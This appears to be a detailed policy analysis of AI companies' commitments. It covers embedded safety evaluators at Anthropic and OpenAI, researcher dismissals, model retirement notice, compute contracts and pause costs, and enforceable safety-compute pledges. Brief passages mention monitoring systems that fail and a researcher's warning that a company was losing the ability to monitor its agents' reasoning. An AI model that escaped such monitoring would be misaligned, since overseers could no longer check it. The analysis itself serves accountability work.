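The signatories also asked companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, to let them speak directly to the board, and to protect them from retaliation. An evaluator should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which stood to gain from generous terms. That is a reason to read their demands with some care, but they also knew from experience which restrictions hinder evaluations.

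### What Anthropic and OpenAI provided

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, 33 days after the pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

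OpenAI took 65 days to announce its four agreements, and they are more limited.

| Agreement | What the evaluator can examine | Period | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams can | From October 2026 | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed claims about specific models, with related code, data and training records | Four months | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it may explain |
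| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One assessment, with a second agreed in outline | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs | Six weeks from early December | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models | During training runs | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

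Within its part of OpenAI's programme, METR can set its own priorities, run experiments on intermediate versions of the model and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But OpenAI chose the training run, so METR would have to ask for more access if the most worrying behaviour appeared in a different one. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR starts with access to much of what the risk teams use.

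The companies also differ on how freely assessors can talk to staff. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak only to employees the company has selected, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. This makes it hard for an employee to tell Apollo about a problem in confidence. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees at all.

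Von Arx said the assessors could not see internal messages, which might show, for example, that engineers had argued about a safety test before someone decided to skip it. Anthropic compared METR's access to that of its own risk teams, which suggests that METR can see more, but CNA's account of the terms does not mention staff messages.

Even METR's access to Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The open letter would have allowed an exception for customer data but not a general one for architecture. The lack of access to architecture may not matter much when METR is studying how a model behaves or how the company supervises it, but it could matter if METR wanted to check a claim about how a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

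METR is also the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval. OpenAI has brought in more organisations under its new programme, as the open letter recommended, but it has given none of them access as broad as METR's at Anthropic.

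### Who controls the findings

Before announcing these terms, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. A person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had become more open as the talks went on. The final agreement lets Anthropic require certain redactions but not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

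METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. For example, Anthropic could remove the strongest evidence for a report's conclusion that a monitoring system often failed. Readers would still see the conclusion, and METR could tell them it thought the redaction was unjustified, but they would have to decide how far to trust METR without seeing that evidence.

Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". The rule against hiding something merely because it is unfavourable also covers what OpenAI lets Apollo see, though OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons. The rule is hard to enforce because a damaging record may also contain a trade secret. Apollo's right to describe what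 it couldn't see gives OpenAI some reason not to overuse the exceptions.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted report. Transluce is not accepting payment for the work, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

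Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they cannot publish any results about internal-only models. This makes their work less useful to the public, because one of the main reasons to work inside a developer is to study models before release. The board committee may learn that such a model is dangerous, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

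Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, differs in that its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence. Its work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to show the public whether they are safe.

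### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

OpenAI has not yet provided the access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee, and it had no obvious reason to play down an agreement it had just signed. Apollo described its pilot as having "scoped rules of access", although it had argued in September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. In December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

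Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. He was also troubled that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge of September 12. The accord's request for independent assessments is easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-like access. If OpenAI now measures itself only against the accord, it is reinterpreting its promise, as it seems to have done with the 20% compute pledge.

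OpenAI replies that this is a first phase and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his promise. The terms of the second assessment will be much better evidence of whether OpenAI intends to keep it than another statement of support for evaluators.

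OpenAI's other defence, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, is weaker. No standard has the force of law, but the open letter had proposed specific conditions two months before OpenAI announced its programme. Some evaluators had also begun using AEF-1, a published set of operating conditions for outside assessments, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. OpenAI could have adopted either set of conditions or explained why it rejected them.

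### The dismissal of three researchers

Access to employees is less useful if they are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside.

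Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

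OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had confirmed violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Balesni invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers leaked something important or OpenAI used a minor breach as an excuse without seeing the communications and the rules.

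The dismissals may discourage cooperation with evaluators even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Employees who don't know what the three dismissed employees did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid evaluators altogether. A list of approved contacts could help, because employees on it could show that the company authorised the conversation, but it would not protect someone who notices a problem and isn't on the list.

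Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. But OpenAI didn't cut METR off, and the November agreements give it access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Korbak still called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. So far, the agreements support his view that OpenAI would give less access than Altman promised.

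### When a rival buys the customer

Businesses that build on a developer's models are not always protected from losing access to them. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company got less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf had to find capacity from other suppliers and encouraged its users to try a Google model instead.

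Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of his colleagues, and the AI company Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf in July. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access.

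Anthropic had understandable commercial reasons, but they didn't explain the short notice. Windsurf still belonged to its original owners, and its customers had done nothing wrong. Even if Anthropic expected to lose Windsurf as a partner, it could have given the company a month to move its users. Acting quickly saved Anthropic some scarce compute, but it also showed other firms that built on Claude that they could lose access over a rumoured takeover.

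OpenAI gave Cursor, another maker of programming tools, much more time. On August 28, 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed a cut-off date of November 12, 76 days later. SpaceX develops the Grok models, so OpenAI would otherwise have been supplying a direct competitor's product.

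Seventy-six days may be enough to connect a programming tool to another model, particularly if the tool already offers users a choice of models. A customer that has spent a year adapting its software to one model's behavior may need longer. It also has to test the replacement, because a new model can score better overall and still fail at a task the business depends on.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have broken a public promise of access. Their private contracts with Windsurf and Cursor may have contained stronger terms, but ordinary terms of service usually let a supplier withdraw. These cases also differ from the usual hold-up over price. Each company wanted to stop serving a customer because of who owned it or might soon own it, so offering a higher price would not necessarily have helped.

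A developer may also withdraw access because of something the customer did. In August 2025 Anthropic blocked OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. The two companies still published safety tests of each other's models later that month, which suggests that a takeover or business dispute that ends a customer's commercial access need not end a safety evaluator's access too.

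### Notice before a model disappears

Customers can lose access to a model even if they stay on good terms with its developer. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, and *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "our best AI system yet". At the same time, OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, without giving people enough warning to prepare.

Many users objected to the removal of GPT-4o. Some had built their work around it, and others had become attached to its conversational style. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it. Because he made this promise after the first removal, whether he kept it depends on how much notice OpenAI gave before the second.

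On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it left the model available for the time being to businesses that used it through their own software. The small share supports retiring GPT-4o, since running an old model uses chips that could serve many more people. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, and low usage did not make it necessary to remove the model so soon.

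OpenAI gave 15 days' notice. Altman had never defined "plenty", so one cannot prove that OpenAI broke the promise, but most users would have expected more notice after the trouble in August. Anthropic's policy on retiring models promises business customers at least 60 days' notice, which is specific enough for customers to check whether Anthropic keeps its promise.

Even a definite notice period only delays the loss of access to a model, and it protects customers only if it gives them enough time to switch. Suppose a hospital has tested one version of a model for summarising patients' records and would need 90 days to test a replacement (the figures are invented). With 60 days' notice, it would have to stop using the tool for a month or use a model it hadn't finished testing.

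### Keeping a model and letting people use it

In November 2025 Anthropic made a much longer-lasting promise, to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of those it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic existed. Without its weights, a model would be practically impossible to bring back. Anthropic's reasons included users who valued particular models, researchers who might want to study them later, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

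Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is easy to believe because storing them costs little. As an illustration, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, one copy would cost $50 a month to store. Anthropic would gain almost nothing by deleting the weights and might want them later for its own research.

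Running a model for customers is much more expensive than storing its weights, because it takes up chips that could run something newer. Anthropic did not promise to keep every model it preserved available to customers. A company that depends on a retired Claude model may be reassured that the weights still exist, but it cannot use them in its work. The promise to preserve the weights would also end if Anthropic went out of business, which is when customers might most want a copy.

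Open weights avoid this problem because downloaded copies would survive even if the developer went out of business. But OpenAI acknowledges that if someone modifies one of its open models to cause harm, the company cannot revoke access or add safeguards.

Meta was the best-known American company to publish weights, with its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He argued, plausibly, that giving models away would not undercut Meta's business because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He had also said that Meta might stop if a model's capabilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

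In 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta released Llama 4 that April and Muse Spark a year later, but kept Muse Spark's weights private. It said it hoped to publish later versions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August 2026, so it had not abandoned the practice altogether.

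Zuckerberg had described a general policy without promising to publish any particular future model, and Meta had left itself room to change that policy, so Muse Spark was a change of policy rather than a clear breach. But people had relied on the policy. A business that chose Llama in 2024 might reasonably have expected to keep running Meta's best models on its own servers, and may have trained staff and bought equipment with that in mind.

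After April 2026, such a business could use Llama 4 exactly as before. It could correct the model's faults, adapt it to new work and move it to a different cloud company without asking Meta. But it couldn't run Muse Spark on its own servers, and its copy of Llama 4 became a poorer substitute as the closed models improved.

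## What do compute suppliers guarantee, and what do their contracts do to safety promises?

Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting its access to Claude. Anthropic could itself lose access to compute, because it rents or leases most of what it uses from other companies, several of which sell rival models. But unlike most of its own customers, Anthropic has multi-year contracts with its suppliers.

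The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering describes many of these contracts. The public terms are fairly precise about what Anthropic must pay, but much vaguer about what a supplier owes if the chips arrive late or if the supplier would rather use them itself.

### What Anthropic must pay

Anthropic's reported commitments grew with almost every draft of its IPO filing. In September, it expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years with six partners and would owe about 80% of that whatever happened, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The public version of October 26 left the total blank. MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that this estimate mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

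On November 2 Anthropic disclosed a total it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the company also expected to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. By November 10 the first total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

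These totals count different things, so Anthropic didn't sign $383 billion of new contracts between September and November. But some of the growth was real, since its minimum payment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in the October draft.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main terms as they stood on October 26. SpaceXAI is the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, and Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips.

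| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google doesn't fix |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach that Microsoft doesn't fix, or for instalments it doesn't deliver |
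| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, plus interest | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or doesn't fix a serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | If Lambda misses delivery milestones or doesn't fix a serious breach; either side can end most of the deal if Lambda has no site in time |
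| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | After a serious breach that AMD doesn't fix |

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it will owe the other $20 billion for capacity it never used. Mint's *Explained* calls this a true-up provision.

These harsh-looking terms give Amazon some protection when it builds more capacity for Anthropic. Amazon already has a whole data-centre campus, Rainier, dedicated to Anthropic's models. Without a minimum payment, Anthropic could wait until the new capacity was ready and then demand a lower price.

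Broadcom has taken on more of the risk. In a $63 billion deal announced on October 26, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). In a hypothetical case where $40 is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20, Broadcom would pay $9 to bring the total to $29, and the lenders would lose the other $11. In the actual deal, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion.

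The equipment includes tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them, so it makes sense that lenders wanted a guarantee. In an earlier deal with a similar structure, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, according to the research group Epoch AI. The trade publication Capacity reports that Google separately guaranteed the data centres that house the chips.

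### What the suppliers must deliver

Anthropic warned investors that suppliers' compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". The warning suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider its contracts complete protection. It doesn't prove that the contracts allow suppliers to do this, since companies use a prospectus to list almost everything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's list of risks takes up 93 pages. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also mentioned delays in connecting data centres to the power grid and possible chip shortages.

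If capacity arrives late, the disclosed remedies mostly let Anthropic stop paying or leave. Nscale can bill it only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Google, which agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026, negotiated a similar right. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Google could terminate the deal if SpaceX didn't provide access to the chips by September 30.

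A right to leave the contract protects a developer's money better than its plans. Suppose a developer has reserved chips for a training run in March, and in February the supplier delays delivery until September. The developer can leave and keep its money, but other suppliers may have no chips left to rent. Anthropic says that it consistently has more customer demand than compute, and that short-term capacity usually costs more.

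A developer in that position would rather have replacement chips at the supplier's expense, or damages that cover its lost revenue. Tom's Hardware mentions neither in its account of Anthropic's contracts. It also doesn't specify how serious a breach must be, how long a supplier has to fix it, or how a cloud company must divide scarce chips between its own models and its customers'. The division of chips may matter most to Anthropic, because a supplier could meet every delivery date and still give its own models the newest chips.

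The SpaceXAI contract is much more flexible for both sides. In May, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month and that either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with notice possible only after the initial periods.

From March 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceX will be able to end the contract with 90 days' notice. This would make a long pause cheaper for Anthropic, because it could stop paying a very large bill within three months. But SpaceX could also take back the chips, which it may want for Grok, or threaten to do so unless Anthropic agreed to a higher price. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace compute that it usually orders 12 to 18 months ahead.

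Broadcom's leases with Anthropic are at the other extreme, because neither company can cancel them except on default.

### When suppliers are shareholders and rivals

Many of Anthropic's suppliers own part of it or have agreed to invest. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, but Mint reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12% and comes with no votes or board seat. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a separate $26 billion share sale that Anthropic planned alongside its public offering.

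With a 12% stake, Amazon would lose only about $12 in share value for every $100 it overcharged Anthropic. General Motors' 60% stake in Fisher Body was a much stronger restraint, and economists still disagree about whether it worked. Amazon's stake probably matters more as a reason to keep Anthropic in business. The shares carry no votes, so Amazon can't use them to make Anthropic buy more from it.

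But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The companies increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor and were unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

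The suppliers also have leverage over Anthropic's sales, since 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud services. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic worried the suppliers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute. They would lose some revenue by doing so, because they take a cut when they sell Claude.

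Anthropic protects itself with software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. Portable software makes it easier for any developer to switch suppliers if one tries to exploit its dependence. But Anthropic is less independent than its list of suppliers suggests. By Tom's Hardware's figures, about half of its commitments are for TPUs, whether Google, Broadcom or another company provides them.

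The minimum payments also limit what Anthropic can gain by switching. If it is spending less than its Amazon minimum and moves some work to Google, it will pay Google more but save nothing at Amazon, because it must make up the shortfall. Having four kinds of chip therefore gives Anthropic more leverage over its next order than over contracts it has already signed. That leverage is still very valuable while Anthropic is growing fast, because a supplier that treats it badly now may lose a much larger contract later.

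AMD's investment in Anthropic is an example of this leverage. AMD wanted a large customer for its newest AI chips, and Anthropic got an investor and another supplier. But Anthropic can't cancel the AMD contract at will either.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on cloud companies by leasing chips itself while partners provide the buildings and power. Whoever controls an asset can decide what the contract leaves open, so this should give Anthropic more say when something unexpected happens. But Anthropic also has to pay more of the bills if it doesn't need the chips.

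### How OpenAI's contracts compare

OpenAI has filed for its own public offering only confidentially, so outsiders know about its contracts mostly from announcements and from its suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Microsoft. In return for this and other terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. A week later OpenAI committed $38 billion to Amazon over seven years. These amounts are comparable to Anthropic's, but the announcements didn't include what OpenAI would owe if it used less than it had committed to, or what the suppliers would owe if they delivered late.

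That October, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises, so it has a reason other than a penalty to keep buying the chips. In AMD's arrangement with Anthropic, AMD is the one buying shares.

Companies can also announce large deals before signing a binding contract. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed Nvidia's systems. Two months later Nvidia told investors that it might never reach a final agreement. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan, is also hard to compare with Anthropic's commitments, because OpenAI expected to share the costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

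### What a pause would cost

On November 10 Anthropic disclosed that $70.7 billion of its commitments would come due in the year to September 30, 2027. Spread evenly, that is about $8.1 billion every six weeks. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it delays its next pretraining run, so the $8.1 billion is not the cost of a six-week delay.

Anthropic can also use at least some of the chips it had meant for pretraining to serve customers instead of leaving them idle, because it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It does a lot of work that it could postpone. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use took up at least 66% of its compute spending, while serving customers took up at most 27%. The company doesn't disclose how much it spent on pretraining.

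Suppose the delayed run would have used a quarter of the capacity, or about $2 billion of the $8.1 billion, and customers would pay $3 billion to use those chips (the quarter and the $3 billion are invented). The delay would bring in extra money at first, but Anthropic would lose money later, when its next model reached customers six weeks late and some of them had moved to a rival. That loss could be smaller or much larger than $8.1 billion, and it can't be estimated from the compute bill.

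Fixed bills matter more if a developer promises to withdraw a model that customers already use. Usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the company withdrew its best model after finding it dangerous, much of that revenue could stop at once, while the bills would continue. Even a pause that only stopped its growth could cause trouble, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, slightly less than it owes under these commitments, and it must also pay its staff.

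On September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of bills at that rate with no revenue. It also expected about $84.6 billion from its share sales. Banks might not extend all the credit in a crisis, but Mowshowitz notes that the company already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. So at the end of 2026, Anthropic could not plausibly claim that its compute bills kept it from stopping for six weeks, or even six months.

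That could change, because the bills grow. According to Mint (2026), about half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves roughly $380 billion for the following 39 months, or about $117 billion a year, so six weeks of bills would come to more than $13 billion. Anthropic will be able to afford this if its revenue grows as quickly as it hopes. Otherwise, its promise to stop will become harder to keep while its models are becoming more capable.

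A pause that cut Anthropic's revenue could also make some of its financing more expensive. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments, including during a pause, by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes usually carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price. The higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year on $10 billion of notes.

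Amazon's promise of up to $15 billion in financing might have a similar effect. Mint reports that Amazon will release the money as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity, in which case a pause that slowed Anthropic's expansion could delay the money. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites Amazon's quarterly report as describing a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets its own delivery milestones. If that is right, a pause by Anthropic need not affect the financing.

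Anthropic's exit rights would be little help in a safety pause. The exits that Tom's Hardware lists, apart from the one in the SpaceXAI contract, depend mainly on a supplier's failure to perform, so a failed safety test would not release Anthropic from its minimum payments. Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice, which could save it up to $3.1 billion a month in a long pause but nothing in a six-week one.

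Suppliers might agree to postpone some rent, since Broadcom, for example, could lose tens of billions of dollars if Anthropic defaulted. But they earn more when Anthropic expands, so they would have little reason to encourage a longer pause. Mowshowitz took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay is an exception, though a small one for a company with so much cash.

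Fixed compute bills can make it easier to keep a promise of compute for safety research when customer demand falls, because the developer has already paid for the spare chips and can give researchers time on them almost for free. When customers want every available chip, each hour of research costs the developer the revenue it could have earned from those customers. A pledge like OpenAI's 20% is therefore hardest to keep during a boom, when a company is most likely to make one.

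### What suppliers promise everyone else

Cloud companies and chipmakers also promise free compute. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives academics access to computing power and AI models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology to it, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The combined $50 million would cover about six hours of Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027.

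Such promises cost a large supplier so little that it has hardly any reason to break them. The pilot has since supported hundreds of research projects, so a good deal of the compute arrived, but the number of projects doesn't show whether each company delivered everything it promised. Dollar figures can mislead too, because a supplier can value its credits at list price even if it would otherwise have left the chips idle. A better measure would be how many hours researchers used on each type of chip.

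Nvidia made a promise that affects many more people when it agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face and said it would keep the site open. Hugging Face hosts models and makes software that helps developers run them on many companies' chips. "Open" could mean that anyone can still download models for free, or that the site will keep supporting chips that compete with Nvidia's.

Nvidia has a good reason to keep Hugging Face's downloads free, because people who download models need chips to run them. It has less reason to help them use AMD's or Google's chips, and could let support for those chips fall behind while keeping the site open to everyone. Users could keep the models they had already downloaded, and because much of Hugging Face's software is open source, other programmers could maintain their own versions. They would find it harder to move the site's huge audience, which makes new models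 easy to find.

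## How can a promise to invest in safety be written so that it binds?

Nvidia never defined "open", so it could keep Hugging Face open in one sense while closing it in another. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to alignment left similar room for interpretation. A lawyer for the researchers who joined because of that pledge would have wanted terms that OpenAI could not reinterpret later.

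### The pledge as an enforceable clause

The lawyer might have proposed something like this (the terms and figures are invented):

1. Schedule A lists the AI chips that OpenAI owned or had ordered under signed contracts on July 5, 2023. Together they can do as much work as 100,000 chips of a named type.
2. From October 1, 2023, to June 30, 2027, OpenAI will reserve the equivalent of 20,000 of those chips for alignment research in every quarter.
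3. Research qualifies if its main purpose is to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Monitoring products, training models for sale and running tests that OpenAI already owes to someone else do not qualify.
4. An independent auditor will check the records of which jobs had the use of which chips, and will publish the total within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If OpenAI withholds the records, the auditor will report a total of zero.
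5. Any member of the alignment team, or an outside trustee, may take a shortfall to arbitration. OpenAI may not punish anyone for complaining.
6. For every missing chip-hour, OpenAI will forfeit 1.25 times that quarter's market rent for a chip-hour. The money will come from an escrow account, which a third party controls, and will go to an outside research fund.
7. OpenAI may change these terms only if the trustee agrees.

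The original wording left OpenAI to settle these points later. "Secured" could mean only chips already running, or it could include chips on order. A count of chips would let OpenAI give researchers its slowest ones, so the redrafted clause measures how much work the chips can do.

The 2023 pledge set no amount for any part of the four years, so nobody could prove a breach before July 2027. Under the redrafted clause, the auditor would have published a figure for the last quarter of 2023 by the end of January 2024, more than three months before OpenAI disbanded the team. Researchers don't need the same amount of compute every month, so a fuller version of the clause might let the team, but not OpenAI, carry unused hours forward.

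A promise to "reserve" the chips avoids two problems that other verbs would create. OpenAI could keep a promise to "offer" them by doing so at short notice on a holiday weekend, and it could miss the target under a promise to "use" them because the team had no experiment ready.

OpenAI later told senators that the pledge had always covered safety work throughout the company. Term 3 rules out that reading. Term 5 would have let Fortune's anonymous sources complain openly without fear of punishment.

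### Relabelled work

An auditor can check how many hours a job ran and on which chips. The researchers' effort is harder to verify, and whether they discovered anything important is harder still. The redrafted clause therefore measures compute, although the public wants safer models.

A developer can exploit this difference by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Suppose that of every 100 units of compute, a developer uses 12 to monitor its products, 5 to train models to refuse harmful requests and 3 on alignment research (again, the figures are invented). It promises to spend 20% of its compute on "AI safety". If all three uses count, it has already met the target. If only alignment research counts, it has to devote another 17 units to it.

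OpenAI could do this with the monitoring system that Constantin described, whose overhead of about 20% happens to match the pledge.

A narrow definition can also distort effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains that when someone has several tasks and only one is easy to measure, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may teach only what is on the test. A developer that owes chip-hours might likewise run the same experiment repeatedly, or leave the chips with a team too small to use them well.

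The clause could also require a minimum number of experienced researchers, since an auditor can check payroll records and the developer would rather have those people working on products. It could require the team to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat its experiments. But no arbitrator could decide whether the team had solved alignment, so tying the forfeit to success would lead mainly to arguments about what success meant.

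### How large the forfeit must be

Let G be what the developer gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that someone proves the breach, and F the forfeit. A developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

pF ≥ G.

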